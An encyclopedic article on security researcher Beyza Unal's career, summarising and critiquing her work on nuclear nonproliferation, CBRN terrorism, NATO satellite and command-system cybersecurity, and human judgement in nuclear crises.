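# Beyza Unal: career and work on nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and military AI

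## Doctoral research on nuclear nonproliferation and early work at NATO

Beyza Unal is a security researcher who works on nuclear weapons policy, cybersecurity and, more recently, military uses of artificial intelligence. She earned a doctorate in international studies from Old Dominion University in 2014 and also worked in a strategic analysis branch at NATO. In 2015 she joined Chatham House, a London research institute on international affairs, where she became Deputy Director of the International Security Programme. By June 2024 she headed the Science, Technology and International Security Unit at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

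### Nonproliferation, disarmament and the treaty that joins them

Unal's dissertation relies on a distinction between nonproliferation, which means preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to those who lack them, and disarmament, which means reducing or eliminating weapons that states already hold. Arms control is less ambitious than disarmament. It covers agreed limits on the numbers, types, testing or use of weapons, and can leave large arsenals in place. Governments with nuclear weapons are usually keen on nonproliferation but unenthusiastic about disarmament.

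The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, links nonproliferation to disarmament. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass weapons on. All members, including these five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Many states without weapons have complained for decades that they kept their promises while the five did not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

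### The argument of the dissertation

Unal defended the dissertation *Nuclear Security Complexes: An Alternative Approach to Nuclear Nonproliferation* on 1 October 2014, according to Old Dominion University's public notice, *GPIS Dissertation Defense 10/1* (2014). Regina Karp, the director of the university's graduate programme in international studies, supervised the work and chaired a committee that also included Steve Yetiv and Peter Schulman. Unal started from regional security complex theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver did the most to develop. Another dissertation under Karp, by Sabine Hirschauer, had already applied Buzan and Wæver's work on how an issue becomes a security issue to mass rape in Bosnia and Rwanda, according to an abstract in the university's *GPIS Bulletin* (2012).

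That theory starts from the premise that most threats travel more easily over short distances than over long ones, so neighbouring states worry chiefly about each other. When one state buys missiles, the state next door feels it has to respond. Over time, it becomes impossible to understand one state's security policy without looking at the others'. Buzan calls such a cluster of states a regional security complex, and the Middle East is a standard example. Dilek, Iseri and Celik, in *Turkey's Regional Powerhood Within Regional (In)Security Complex*, present the regional layer as an addition to the analysis of great-power politics, one that includes both material and non-material dealings between neighbours.

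EDAM, an Istanbul research centre, described Western fears of a "proliferation cascade" in which an Iranian bomb would tempt Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia to seek nuclear weapons too. It noted that Turkey's nuclear plans had come under the same suspicion.

Unal writes that the theory explains nuclear behaviour "to some extent", and she keeps its method of sorting states into groups. She rejects sorting them by geography because she holds that nuclear issues are "inherently transnational, not regional". There is decent evidence for this premise outside the dissertation. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, bought parts in Europe and commissioned others in Malaysia, so a study of any single region would have missed much of it. Unal also objects to policies that deal with one state at a time, such as "tailored" deterrence,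 which a government designs around a single adversary. She considers this too narrow because it is bilateral, serves a national interest and leaves out global concerns.

In place of regions, Unal groups states by three characteristics:

- whether they face a threat;
- how democratic they are in the nuclear field;
- whether they belong to nuclear organisations and comply with the major nuclear treaties.

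From these she builds three core groups, which she calls the material, liberal and norms-based security complexes and pictures as overlapping circles. The labels match three schools of international relations theory: realism, which stresses power and threat; liberalism, which stresses domestic institutions and cooperation; and constructivism, which stresses shared norms. A state may sit in one circle only, in the overlap of two, or in the centre where all three meet, which makes seven possible groups. A state can share a group with a distant state and not with its neighbour. The model has no group for a state with none of the three characteristics.

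Democracy "in the nuclear field" seems to be a narrower test than democracy in general, presumably based on how far parliaments and the public can see and influence nuclear decisions. The difference might matter for a country like Israel, which holds competitive elections but whose governments have never officially acknowledged a nuclear arsenal.

Unal applies the model to Iran, Israel, Turkey and the United States. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran joined, but in 2005 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its inspection agreement. Turkey also joined, has no nuclear weapons of its own, and relies on the American nuclear guarantee as a NATO member. Unal finds that the three Middle Eastern states follow different nuclear policies despite sharing regional security concerns, and that their relationship with the United States is "a fundamental factor" in their nuclear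 decisions. The United States is committed by treaty to defend Turkey, has tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal since about 1969, and has sanctioned Iran for decades.

She also argues that the American national interest lies more in nonproliferation, while the global interest lies in disarmament. The United States, in her view, should stop treating one as if it were the other and find "equal ground" on which both policies can work together. She suggests this could produce a nuclear policy that engages every actor, including those left out when policy focuses on one adversary at a time.

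This is close to a restatement of the treaty's bargain, and it is easier to defend on that basis than from the four cases. Even if relations with Washington shape what Ankara, Jerusalem and Tehran decide, American disarmament would not necessarily change those decisions. Sceptics can point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea all became nuclear powers while the US stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 4,800 in 2013. A supporter of Unal's view could reply that the cuts resulted from arms control with Moscow and that Washington never offered them as its side of a global deal, so nobody has really tried the policy she proposes.

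### How well the model holds up

Iran, Israel and Turkey show that a shared region is not enough to determine a state's nuclear policy. The four cases provide much weaker evidence about the seven groups. They can cover at most four, which leaves at least three without an example and no way to check whether states in those groups behave as the model suggests. A stronger test would compare states from different regions that belong to the same group to see whether they act alike.

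India, Pakistan and Israel all face threats, stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, but they support the model less in such a test than they first appear to, because governments that want the bomb have an obvious reason to stay out of a treaty that forbids it. Using compliance with nuclear treaties to explain nuclear behaviour also risks circular reasoning, since compliance is itself a kind of nuclear behaviour. Unal's third characteristic also combines membership with compliance, although a state can be a member and have a poor compliance record, as Iran does. Israel never signed the treaty, so its compliance cannot be judged in the same way.

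The finding about Washington is probably the most interesting thing in the dissertation, but it has a further problem. A state's relationship with the United States is not one of the three characteristics. It might fall under the first, threat, since Washington threatens Iran and protects Turkey, but then "threat" has to be defined very broadly. The United States is also both one of the four cases and a cause of what happens in the other three. With so few states and so many possible influences on them, the comparison cannot separate the effect of American policy from that of threat, democracy or treaty membership.

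A defender of the regional theory could reasonably reply that Buzan and Wæver predict that neighbours' policies will depend on each other, not that they will be the same. Rivals who watch each other closely may well end up with different policies, such as an undeclared arsenal in Israel and an enrichment programme in Iran that stops short of a weapon. American influence is also consistent with the theory, which uses the term "penetration" for an outside power allying itself with states inside a region. Turkey is an awkward case for Unal's purpose as well, because Buzan and Wæver treat it as an "insulator", a state that stands between regional complexes and belongs fully to none. If Turkey is on the edge of the Middle East, its different nuclear policy is unsurprising. *The Ambitious Insulator*, a journal article, revisits Turkey's classification as an insulator.

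Later research has not settled the debate. *Turkish Security Policymaking on Nuclear Issues*, a University of Maryland dissertation, found that alliance politics, the modernisation of Turkey's defence industry and regional influence mainly guide Turkish decisions on nuclear matters. Alliance politics fits Unal's emphasis on Washington and regional influence fits the regional theory, but the defence industry fits neither very well. *Unintended Survivability* (2022), a Virginia Tech dissertation, addresses nearly the same question as Unal, why Middle Eastern states took such different nuclear paths, but looks for the answer in how they reacted to Israel's arsenal.

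The model most similar to Unal's is in a doctoral thesis from Singapore. Nah (2015), in *Nuclear disarmament through a realist-liberal-constructivist Mosaic*, also combined the three schools of theory and looked for security, economic and norms-based motives across five cases. One advantage of Nah's cases is that they include South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, so a researcher can compare the country before and after dismantlement and ask what changed. Differences between Iran, Israel and Turkey are harder to interpret because the three differ in so many other ways.

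Both camps can use the war of June 2025 as new evidence. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American forces then struck Iran's nuclear facilities themselves. *Geopolitical Implications of Israel's June 13 Attacks against Iran* treats the Israeli attack as a regional contest with extensive coordination between Israel and the United States. Regional theorists can cite it as a case of one neighbour acting against another's nuclear programme, while Unal's readers can point to Washington's role in the outcome. Nurşin Ateşoğlu Güney, in Insight Turkey (2026), described an open debate over whether the strikes will deter other states from seeking the bomb or push them towards covert programmes like North Korea's. The second outcome would support Unal's complaint that policymakers who target a single state neglect the effect on everyone else.

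### Training and first posts

The published biographies give few dates for Unal's early career. According to the fullest, Secure World Foundation's *Dr. Beyza Unal* (December 2021), she transcribed interviews on Turkish political history and served as an international observer at Iraq's 2010 parliamentary elections during her master's degree. That biography, Chatham House's, and Speakerinnen's *Beyza Unal*, an entry in a directory of speakers, all mention a Fulbright award, from the US government's international exchange programme, without giving the year. None of the three names the university where she took her master's or any earlier degree.

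In 2012 Unal won a competitive fellowship to attend an intensive course on nuclear safeguards at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, according to *Shaping a Global Community* (2017), an Old Dominion University brochure on the graduate programme. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The course therefore trained her in how treaty compliance is checked, and her dissertation later grouped states by that compliance.

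Old Dominion University's *GPIS Bulletin* (2013) advertised the next year's edition, a five-day course in June that was free for those admitted. It covered inspection, material accounting, surveillance, the use of open sources, and state-level analysis, in which inspectors assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole as well as site by site. Case studies covered places where safeguards had run into problems. The course was the first week of a summer internship scheme that the US Department of Energy had funded every year since 2008, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA Next-Generation Safeguards Initiative*, though in 2013 only US citizens could apply for the internships themselves.

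Secure World Foundation also lists workshops that Unal attended with Energy Department funding at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratory and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The James Martin Center was part of the Monterey Institute and helped run the safeguards course, so its entry may refer to the 2012 course. During her doctorate, Unal taught undergraduate international relations courses at Old Dominion.

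Unal worked in the Strategic Analysis Branch of NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which is also based in Norfolk. It is one of NATO's two strategic commands. The other, Allied Command Operations in Belgium, runs the alliance's military operations. Allied Command Transformation prepares for future operations by studying long-term trends, developing doctrine and training, and working out what equipment and skills the allies will need. It now uses the title "Strategic Warfare Development Command". The biographies do not give the dates Unal worked in the branch or list what she wrote there.

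According to Secure World Foundation, Unal worked at NATO's Chicago summit in May 2012 as a social media analyst on a project to develop the alliance's strategic communications. The allies adopted a review there that kept nuclear weapons as a core part of NATO's deterrence, but the foundation does not say which subjects she followed. She probably worked in the Strategic Analysis Branch around this time, because the Old Dominion brochure lists her as a research fellow in nuclear weapons policy at Chatham House from 2015.

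## Research at Chatham House and the rise to deputy director

Unal's first title at Chatham House was research fellow in nuclear weapons policy, which Old Dominion University still used in 2017. *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets* (Unal, 2019) lists her as senior research fellow, so she was promoted between 2017 and July 2019. The earliest dated source to call her Deputy Director of the International Security Programme is the Secure World Foundation biography of 18 December 2021. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that she still held that post in March 2022.

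None of these sources gives the exact date of either promotion or of her departure. She left between March 2022 and June 2024, by which time she was at the UN. Chatham House's *Joyce Hakmeh* lists Hakmeh, a cyber policy specialist, as deputy director from 2022 to 2025, but this does not narrow the range much, since a programme can have two deputies at once.

According to Chatham House, Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist who had directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and sat on Hans Blix's commission on weapons of mass destruction, headed the programme. Lewis was involved in most of Unal's research there. She guided a 2016 study of terrorism, contributed to the meetings behind the 2019 paper and commented on drafts of the 2022 one. She and Unal also wrote a 2018 paper on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems.

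### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Specialists group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. Chemical weapons, such as sarin and chlorine, injure or kill by poisoning. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins that some organisms produce, and an attacker can grow a large supply of an organism from a tiny sample. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material, typically with ordinary explosives, and the explosion would probably kill more people immediately than the radiation. Only a nuclear weapon gets its power from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei.

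Unal worked on chemical and biological weapons as a researcher. Speakerinnen says she led projects on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and researched the cybersecurity of civil nuclear power plants. Chatham House says she also studied how well cities could prepare for a CBRN attack and recover from it, but names no publication. Her biographies list no post at an arms control body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons.

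The main publication from this work is *Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Weapons by Non-State Actors* (Unal and Aghlani, 2016). Sasan Aghlani was a research assistant at Chatham House who had already written with Lewis and others about occasions when states came close to using nuclear weapons. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, commissioned the study because some policies cover such attacks and insurers wanted to know what they might have to pay for.

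Unal and Aghlani drew on published cases and an adapted version of the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. They counted 143 attacks and attempted attacks between 1970 and 2014: 95 chemical, 35 biological and 13 radiological. That is about three a year worldwide, and few were medium-sized or larger. But the costs can be out of proportion to the casualties. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the clean-up cost around $800 million.

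They still thought the threat was getting worse. Some terrorist groups had shown an interest in these weapons, hackers were getting better at sabotaging industrial plants, and advances in biology were making it easier to synthesise deadly viruses. Many of the ingredients also have civilian uses and are sold openly. They also warned about insiders, such as laboratory or nuclear staff who misuse their access.

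The study includes four scenarios: an explosion of sodium cyanide containers in a port, ricin poisoning at a music festival, a dirty bomb in a city centre and a crude nuclear device in a large city. Unal and Aghlani present them as extreme but plausible illustrations, so insurers can use them to consider how large a loss could be, but not how often to expect one. Their recommendations include tighter security at chemical plants, better security and psychological evaluation of staff in laboratories, and replacements for the radioactive materials that hospitals use.

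Later events bear out part of this. Unal and Aghlani mentioned allegations that Islamic State had used mustard gas, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation concluded in August 2016 that it had done so in the Syrian town of Marea. But the British government attributed the best-known chemical attack in Britain since then, the 2018 Salisbury nerve-agent poisoning, to Russian military intelligence. Unal and Aghlani had left attacks by states out of their study, though they acknowledged that the risk from states may be far greater, at least for nuclear weapons.

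### NATO's satellites and communications

Unal also led Chatham House's work on NATO. In her 2019 paper, which the Norwegian Ministry of Defence funded, she examined how cyberattacks on satellites and their ground equipment could affect the alliance. NATO runs a few ground stations and terminals but owns no satellites, so it depends on member states to share what theirs provide.

Unal considered estimates of the probability of a cyberattack too unreliable to use, so she studied threats, weak points and consequences. She found that NATO relies on space for navigation and timing, intelligence, missile defence, communications, weather forecasting and tracking objects in orbit. Navigation and timing, which come mainly from the American GPS, matter most because almost every operation needs them. Much of the communications equipment also uses GPS to keep time, so one failure can quickly cause others.

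She was particularly concerned about equipment on the ground. A terminal in a ground station gives access to a satellite, but operators usually leave it without authentication, such as a password check, to avoid slowing down operations. She also pointed out that altered data, unlike missing data, may be hard to notice, so a commander could act on false information without knowing that anyone had interfered with it.

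Some of her evidence is weaker than it appears. She writes that 68 per cent of American munitions in the 2003 Iraq war used space-based guidance, up from 10 per cent in the first Gulf War, but the figure includes laser- and infrared-guided weapons, which can home in on a target without a satellite signal. Her recent examples from Norway and Finland involved GPS jamming, as she acknowledges, not cyberattacks. Jamming blocks a signal only while the jammer is on, whereas a hacker might change data or take control of the satellite.

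A better example came after publication, on 24 February 2022, when hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine. They got in through the network's management system on the ground, which is close to the kind of weakness Unal had described.

Unal recommended a NATO centre of excellence for space, a cell to monitor space around the clock, and minimum cybersecurity rules for contractors. She also suggested that NATO recognise space as an operational domain alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace. NATO did so later in 2019, as Chatham House has noted. Her paper was probably not the cause, because Reuters had already reported in June that the alliance was planning to do this, and Unal cites that report.

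Unal told Airforce Technology that the most important step was probably a shared "maturity model", with security standards that every member has to follow, but in the paper she warns that standardisation could give all the allies the same weaknesses. The two views are compatible if the standards set a minimum level of protection and members can meet it with different equipment. The problem remained six years later, when Julia Cournoyer, a former research assistant in the programme and one of Unal's co-authors in 2022, proposed a framework for it in *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks* (2025).

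Unal's space research also led to advisory work. She gave the British government written and oral advice for its national submission on space threats, according to Secure World Foundation. The UN General Assembly had invited such submissions in resolution 75/36, a British initiative of December 2020 on norms for responsible behaviour in space, asking states which kinds of conduct they considered threatening. Earlier efforts had concentrated on banning particular weapons, which is difficult because a satellite built for repairs can also disable another satellite. The foundation does not say what Unal advised or how much of her advice the government used. She also advised the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs on where the UN could help keep space usable in the long term.

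The next NATO paper was on the communications commanders use to direct their forces. Its lead author was Yasmin Afina, a lawyer who had worked for UNODA and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and was writing a doctorate on AI in military targeting. With Unal and Lewis, Afina also edited a 2020 collection on nuclear deterrence. The third author, Calum Inverarity, had been the programme's coordinator and later moved to the Open Data Institute.

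Much of *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020) is about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. According to the Chatham House paper, the United States is the only member that has set aside nuclear weapons for NATO's sharing arrangement, under which it keeps B61 bombs in Belgium and other allied countries. The paper was intended to give the public more information about the cyber risks to this part of NATO's work.

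One chapter covers the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear command systems. If both use the same satellite or radio link, an attack meant to disrupt a conventional operation could look like the start of a nuclear one. Another trade-off in the Chatham House paper is how far to centralise decisions. In a centralised system, damage to one part can spread to the rest, while a decentralised one may force an enemy to attack many places at once. The obvious objection to decentralising, at least for nuclear weapons, is that it gives more people the authority to make a terrible mistake.

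The Chatham House paper was fairly open to machine support. It accepted that AI might create problems for nuclear command, but said that simulation and analysing large amounts of data could provide useful information when leaders have very little time. It also predicted that automated tools would play a growing part in finding and fixing weaknesses in critical systems.

### Human judgement in a nuclear crisis

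The 2022 paper is about the people who would receive that information. Unal wrote it with Cournoyer, Inverarity and Afina, and the MacArthur Foundation and the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs funded it. Unal and her co-authors criticize nuclear policy for assuming that decision-makers are rational, when people in a crisis rely heavily on intuition. They call nuclear policy a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem where the parties cannot even agree on what is wrong. Lewis had applied the term to nuclear weapons in 2019.

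Unal and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They also separate bias, which pushes judgements in a consistent direction, from "noise", the random variation that leads equally qualified people to different conclusions from the same facts. They reconstruct three incidents to look for points where a different decision could have led to a worse outcome.

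In the first, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Radar had not confirmed it, and he thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system also rated its warning as highly reliable, which made him more suspicious. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds at 50/50. Sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors. Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the computer, and he was only on shift because a colleague was ill.

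About six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces went on higher alert. An American intelligence officer, Leonard Perroots, advised his commander not to respond in kind. Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert.

The third incident, in 1995, took place when relations were good. Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had sent a notice in advance, but the operators did not have it. According to many accounts, President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes, but some experts interviewed for the paper said that officials staged this the next day.

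The paper concludes that human judgement has often prevented disaster but may not always do so. Its three cases cannot show how reliable that judgement is, because all of them ended well. The background section also describes how Soviet officers under similar pressure mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

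Petrov's case also supports intuition less clearly than Unal and her colleagues suggest. He spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut, but he could have written down and defended most of the reasons he gave. The historian Simon Miles argues that there was no real war scare over Able Archer. Unal and her colleagues cite this dispute but set it aside as irrelevant to their purpose. It seems relevant to their conclusion, though, because Perroots's restraint averted much less if Soviet leaders never expected an attack.

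They expect more automation in nuclear command and control and argue that people must oversee it. Programmers could teach a warning system that a five-missile attack is unlikely, but they cannot foresee every situation, and a system trained in one environment may fail in another. The American warning system also failed in 1983, when it raised no alarm about the Soviet alert. The 1995 case complicates the argument for human oversight, because the satellites worked properly and people misread the information. Oversight is of limited use if people lack the facts they need to question the machine.

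The paper therefore recommends training duty officers to recognise their own biases and to rehearse crises mentally, as some surgeons do before an operation. It also recommends that officers be able to report through more than one chain of command, and that governments release more records of past near misses. It is unclear how much the training would help, as the paper reports no test of it on military officers. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state who spoke at a Chatham House event on the subject, called his own ideas "tentative and exploratory" in *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Ford, 2021). A later Chatham House paper took the work on psychology further.

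Another proposal is to set up centres through which nuclear and non-nuclear states could notify each other of missile tests and other activities. Norway and Russia had no such link in 1995 and still had none in 2022. But Moscow and Washington had a hotline in 1983 and did not use it in either incident, and the warning Norway sent in 1995 went astray. A new centre would help only if governments used it in a crisis and passed its messages to the officers watching the screens.

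## The 2018 paper on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) considered whether hackers could deliberately cause a false alarm like the accidental ones of 1983 and 1995, or stop a nuclear force from working when its owners needed it. They had written a chapter on the subject for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in 2017. Specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and AI met at Chatham House to discuss it that July, and the paper came out in January 2018.

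### How nuclear command and control works

A nuclear state's command and control system has to ensure that its weapons never fire without a proper order and always fire when one is given. A cyberattack could interfere with either requirement.

The public knows more about the American system than about any other. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers look for confirmation from at least two independent kinds of sensor, a rule called "dual phenomenology". If both show an attack, senior commanders and the defense secretary confer with the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers receive the order as a coded message and check that it is genuine. Some weapons also have an electronic lock, a Permissive Action Link, that opens only with the right code.

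There may be very little time for all this. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. Missiles in silos are easy targets, so the president would be under pressure to fire them before they were destroyed. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The equipment is also complicated. The American network consists of as many as 160 different systems, according to Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove*.

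### From old designs to a mistaken launch

Engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were primitive, and they gave little thought to hackers. Governments have since added digital parts, and Unal and Lewis argue that each new part may give an attacker another way in. They list 13 areas at risk, including targeting and weather data, satellite navigation, the links between command centres and missiles, and the laboratories and factories that produce the weapons.

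Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and most countries buy computer chips on the world market. An attacker could therefore tamper with a component before it reaches the armed forces. Hackers breached two defence contractors, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman, in 2010 and attacked a third, Lockheed Martin, in 2011. Companies tend to keep quiet about such breaches because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price, so outsiders cannot easily judge how bad the problem is.

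Militaries often protect important computers by "air-gapping" them, which means keeping them off the internet. Unal and Lewis think this is no longer enough. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached air-gapped computers on a USB stick. A submerged submarine is hard to reach, but it has to return to port, where maintenance crews connect equipment to it. Badly trained staff can also let an attacker in by mistake, and a disloyal employee can do it deliberately. Andrew Futter, a British academic who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, similarly told the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington that people, and the points where they interact with computers, are often the easiest target.

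An attacker who cannot fire a missile might still change what commanders see. Hackers can alter real messages, or use "spoofing" to create false ones that seem to come from a trusted source. If someone interfered with the satellite and radar data together, the rule about two kinds of sensor would offer little protection. An attack may do harm without succeeding, because malware can lie hidden for years and a government can never be sure that its systems are clean. Its leaders might then distrust a true warning or doubt that their own weapons would work, and allies who rely on those weapons for protection might doubt it too.

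Unal and Lewis argue that leaders who rely on false information in a crisis could launch nuclear weapons by mistake. They also warn that if one state has secretly disabled another's weapons, both may take more risks, the attacker because it expects no retaliation and the victim because it still thinks it can retaliate.

### The evidence and its limits

Unal and Lewis worked from public documents, press reports, earlier studies and the discussions at the 2017 meeting. Their best evidence comes from two official tests, neither of which showed that anyone could reach a launch system. In 1997 the US National Security Agency's Eligible Receiver exercise showed that commercial software was enough to hack the American military's telecommunications. In 2008 Congress's auditors found weaknesses in how the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory checked its computer users and encrypted sensitive information.

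The reported incidents are weaker evidence. Hackers reportedly sent commands to German Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015, but Patriots are conventional air-defence missiles. The British aircraft carrier whose outdated Windows software worried critics carries no nuclear weapons. Unal and Lewis rely on a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, as evidence of weaknesses in the silos of American Minuteman missiles. They also cite reports that the United States had sabotaged North Korean missile tests, and note that investigators found British, American and South Korean parts in the wreckage of a North Korean rocket. Someone could plausibly tamper with such parts, but new missiles often fail without being sabotaged, and American or Russian weapons may be much harder to reach.

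The paper also contains some factual slips. Unal and Lewis describe an extremely low frequency radio system as one the US Navy uses to reach submarines, although the navy shut it down in 2004. They credit WikiLeaks with revealing a presidential directive on cyber operations that Edward Snowden leaked. They also write that Russia has an autonomous submarine able to launch ballistic missiles, citing a futurist's blog among other sources, but the craft is a huge nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a warhead itself. The main argument does not depend on these details, but the errors suggest that the technical material needed more checking.

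Secrecy is a bigger problem because the section on command and control relies mainly on American information. Little is available about the other eight nuclear states, as Unal and Lewis acknowledge. They cannot say, for example, how automated Russia's system is today. The Soviet Union built a backup called Perimeter that many people believed would retaliate automatically, but a retired Russian colonel said that a crew still had to carry out the launch order. Secrecy could also hide repairs, so a flaw made public years ago may no longer exist.

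*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* describes the likelihood of *attempted* cyberattacks on these systems as "relatively high and increasing". It gives no figure and says that the probabilities are hard to quantify. It does not estimate how often an attempt would succeed, or how often a successful intrusion would lead to a launch. It also does not rank the possible routes of attack, on the grounds that any one of them could compromise a whole system. That is a fair warning, but it gives little help to a government deciding which weakness to fix first.

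### AI and the recommendations

AI takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper. Unal and Lewis write that it could improve cybersecurity but may also add "new layers of complexity and risk". They see delegating decisions to AI as a possible future danger, because such systems would act on what they had learned from experience rather than on pre-programmed responses. They also warn of automation bias, in which people trust a machine's data without question, and think decision-making machines could make the same mistake with other machines' data. They think close monitoring could reduce the bias, but only if people are sceptical and algorithms can analyse information critically. They want humans to remain responsible, citing past near misses. They do not discuss attackers using AI to find ways into nuclear weapons systems.

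Unal and Lewis mostly recommend ways to slow decisions down and check information. They suggest allowing more time before a launch decision, involving more people in it, and keeping both digital and analogue channels so that one can replace the other. They say governments should consider cybersecurity from the design stage, test components under stress and set up hotlines for cyber incidents, and leaders should take part in crisis simulations themselves instead of sending deputies. They also suggest that submarines may need a cybersecurity team on patrol.

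They also want governments to study possible attacks between nuclear states. They count at least 18 scenarios, apparently by including each of the nine states once as attacker and once as defender. Pairing each attacker with every possible defender would give 72.

One obstacle is that the agencies best placed to find software flaws may prefer to keep them secret for use in their own attacks. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 exploited a flaw that the National Security Agency had kept secret. It would also be hard to gain more time for decisions, at least while governments plan to fire their missiles before incoming ones land.

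### Hackers, headlines and "Cyber Armageddon"

The most dramatic headline was probably SiliconANGLE's *Report claims hackers could start a nuclear war through vulnerable weapons systems* (2018). Unal and Lewis name a mistaken launch as the worst possible consequence of a cyberattack, but they do not present it as likely or as something hackers could cause at will. SiliconANGLE also mistook a list of abilities that cyber risks put in doubt for a list of things intruders could do. One item was the ability to "prevent an inadvertent launch", which makes no sense as a threat from hackers.

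Griffin (2018), in *Nuclear weapons could be launched by mistake because of cyber attacks*, wrote in The Independent that there was a "high chance" of hackers breaking into nuclear systems. The 2018 paper referred to attempted attacks, and Griffin reported its wording correctly later in the article. Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons’ cyber attack risk relatively high, says report* was more accurate, including "attempted" in its opening sentence, though not in its headline.

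Britain's Ministry of Defence replied that it had "absolute confidence" in its measures to protect the country's nuclear weapons, according to Verdict. Some readers of The Times objected that researchers without access to secret specifications could only be guessing. The objection is fair with regard to technical details, but outsiders cannot check the ministry's assurance either.

Unal returned to the subject on 31 March in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), arguing that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities" because the attacker would have to exploit a range of weaknesses to gain physical or virtual access to closed networks. Despite its title, the article is more reassuring about ordinary hackers than the January coverage was. It is consistent with the paper, which names states as the biggest threat but includes criminals and terrorists among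 the possible attackers.

The article presents suspicion as a danger in itself. In a passage reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018), Unal argued that doubts about the weapons' reliability should make governments reconsider how leaders respond to cyber risks in a crisis. The center called her a senior research fellow in April, whereas the January paper lists her as a research fellow, so she was probably promoted in early 2018.

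### Other views of the risk

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) reached similar conclusions that September in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their advisers included insiders from the American system, such as Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command. They concede that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and use accidents to show what such an attack might do. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a warning of missiles heading for the United States. In 2010 a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for nearly an hour.

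The paper's four scenarios are a false warning of attack, a breakdown of communications in a crisis, a tampered component, and the theft of a weapon after its security systems fail. Unal and her co-author consider a faked launch order "less credible", which is another reason to doubt the headlines. Their better answer to the complaint about guesswork is a 2013 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and can see classified material. The Board concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent.

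Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a non-state group or another third party would be the most plausible source of a false warning. A nuclear state has little reason to convince its enemy that missiles are on the way, since the enemy might fire back. Unal, however, thinks only states have the necessary skills. If both views are right, those most able to fake an attack have the least reason to do it, so the scenario is less likely than either the motive or the technical weakness alone would suggest.

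Like Unal and Lewis, they want more time for decisions, but they are more specific about how to get it. One option is to take some missiles off high alert. Another is to let a president order retaliation that would begin only after a delay, perhaps ten hours, and cancel it if the warning proved false. Their advisers disagreed about the second option, partly because a president might give a delayed order too readily.

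In *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence* (2016), Caylor, an American naval officer, had already argued that the risk was extremely low. Caylor pointed out that US nuclear weapons are not online, that their control systems are unlike commercial ones, and that people check every important step. Caylor also argued that only a state with billions of dollars could mount a serious attack, and that deterrence would discourage it from trying. Stuxnet partly answers the point about weapons being offline, since it crossed an air gap, but it also supports the claim that a serious attack is expensive. Caylor deals mostly with sabotage and theft, and says much less about false information reaching a president.

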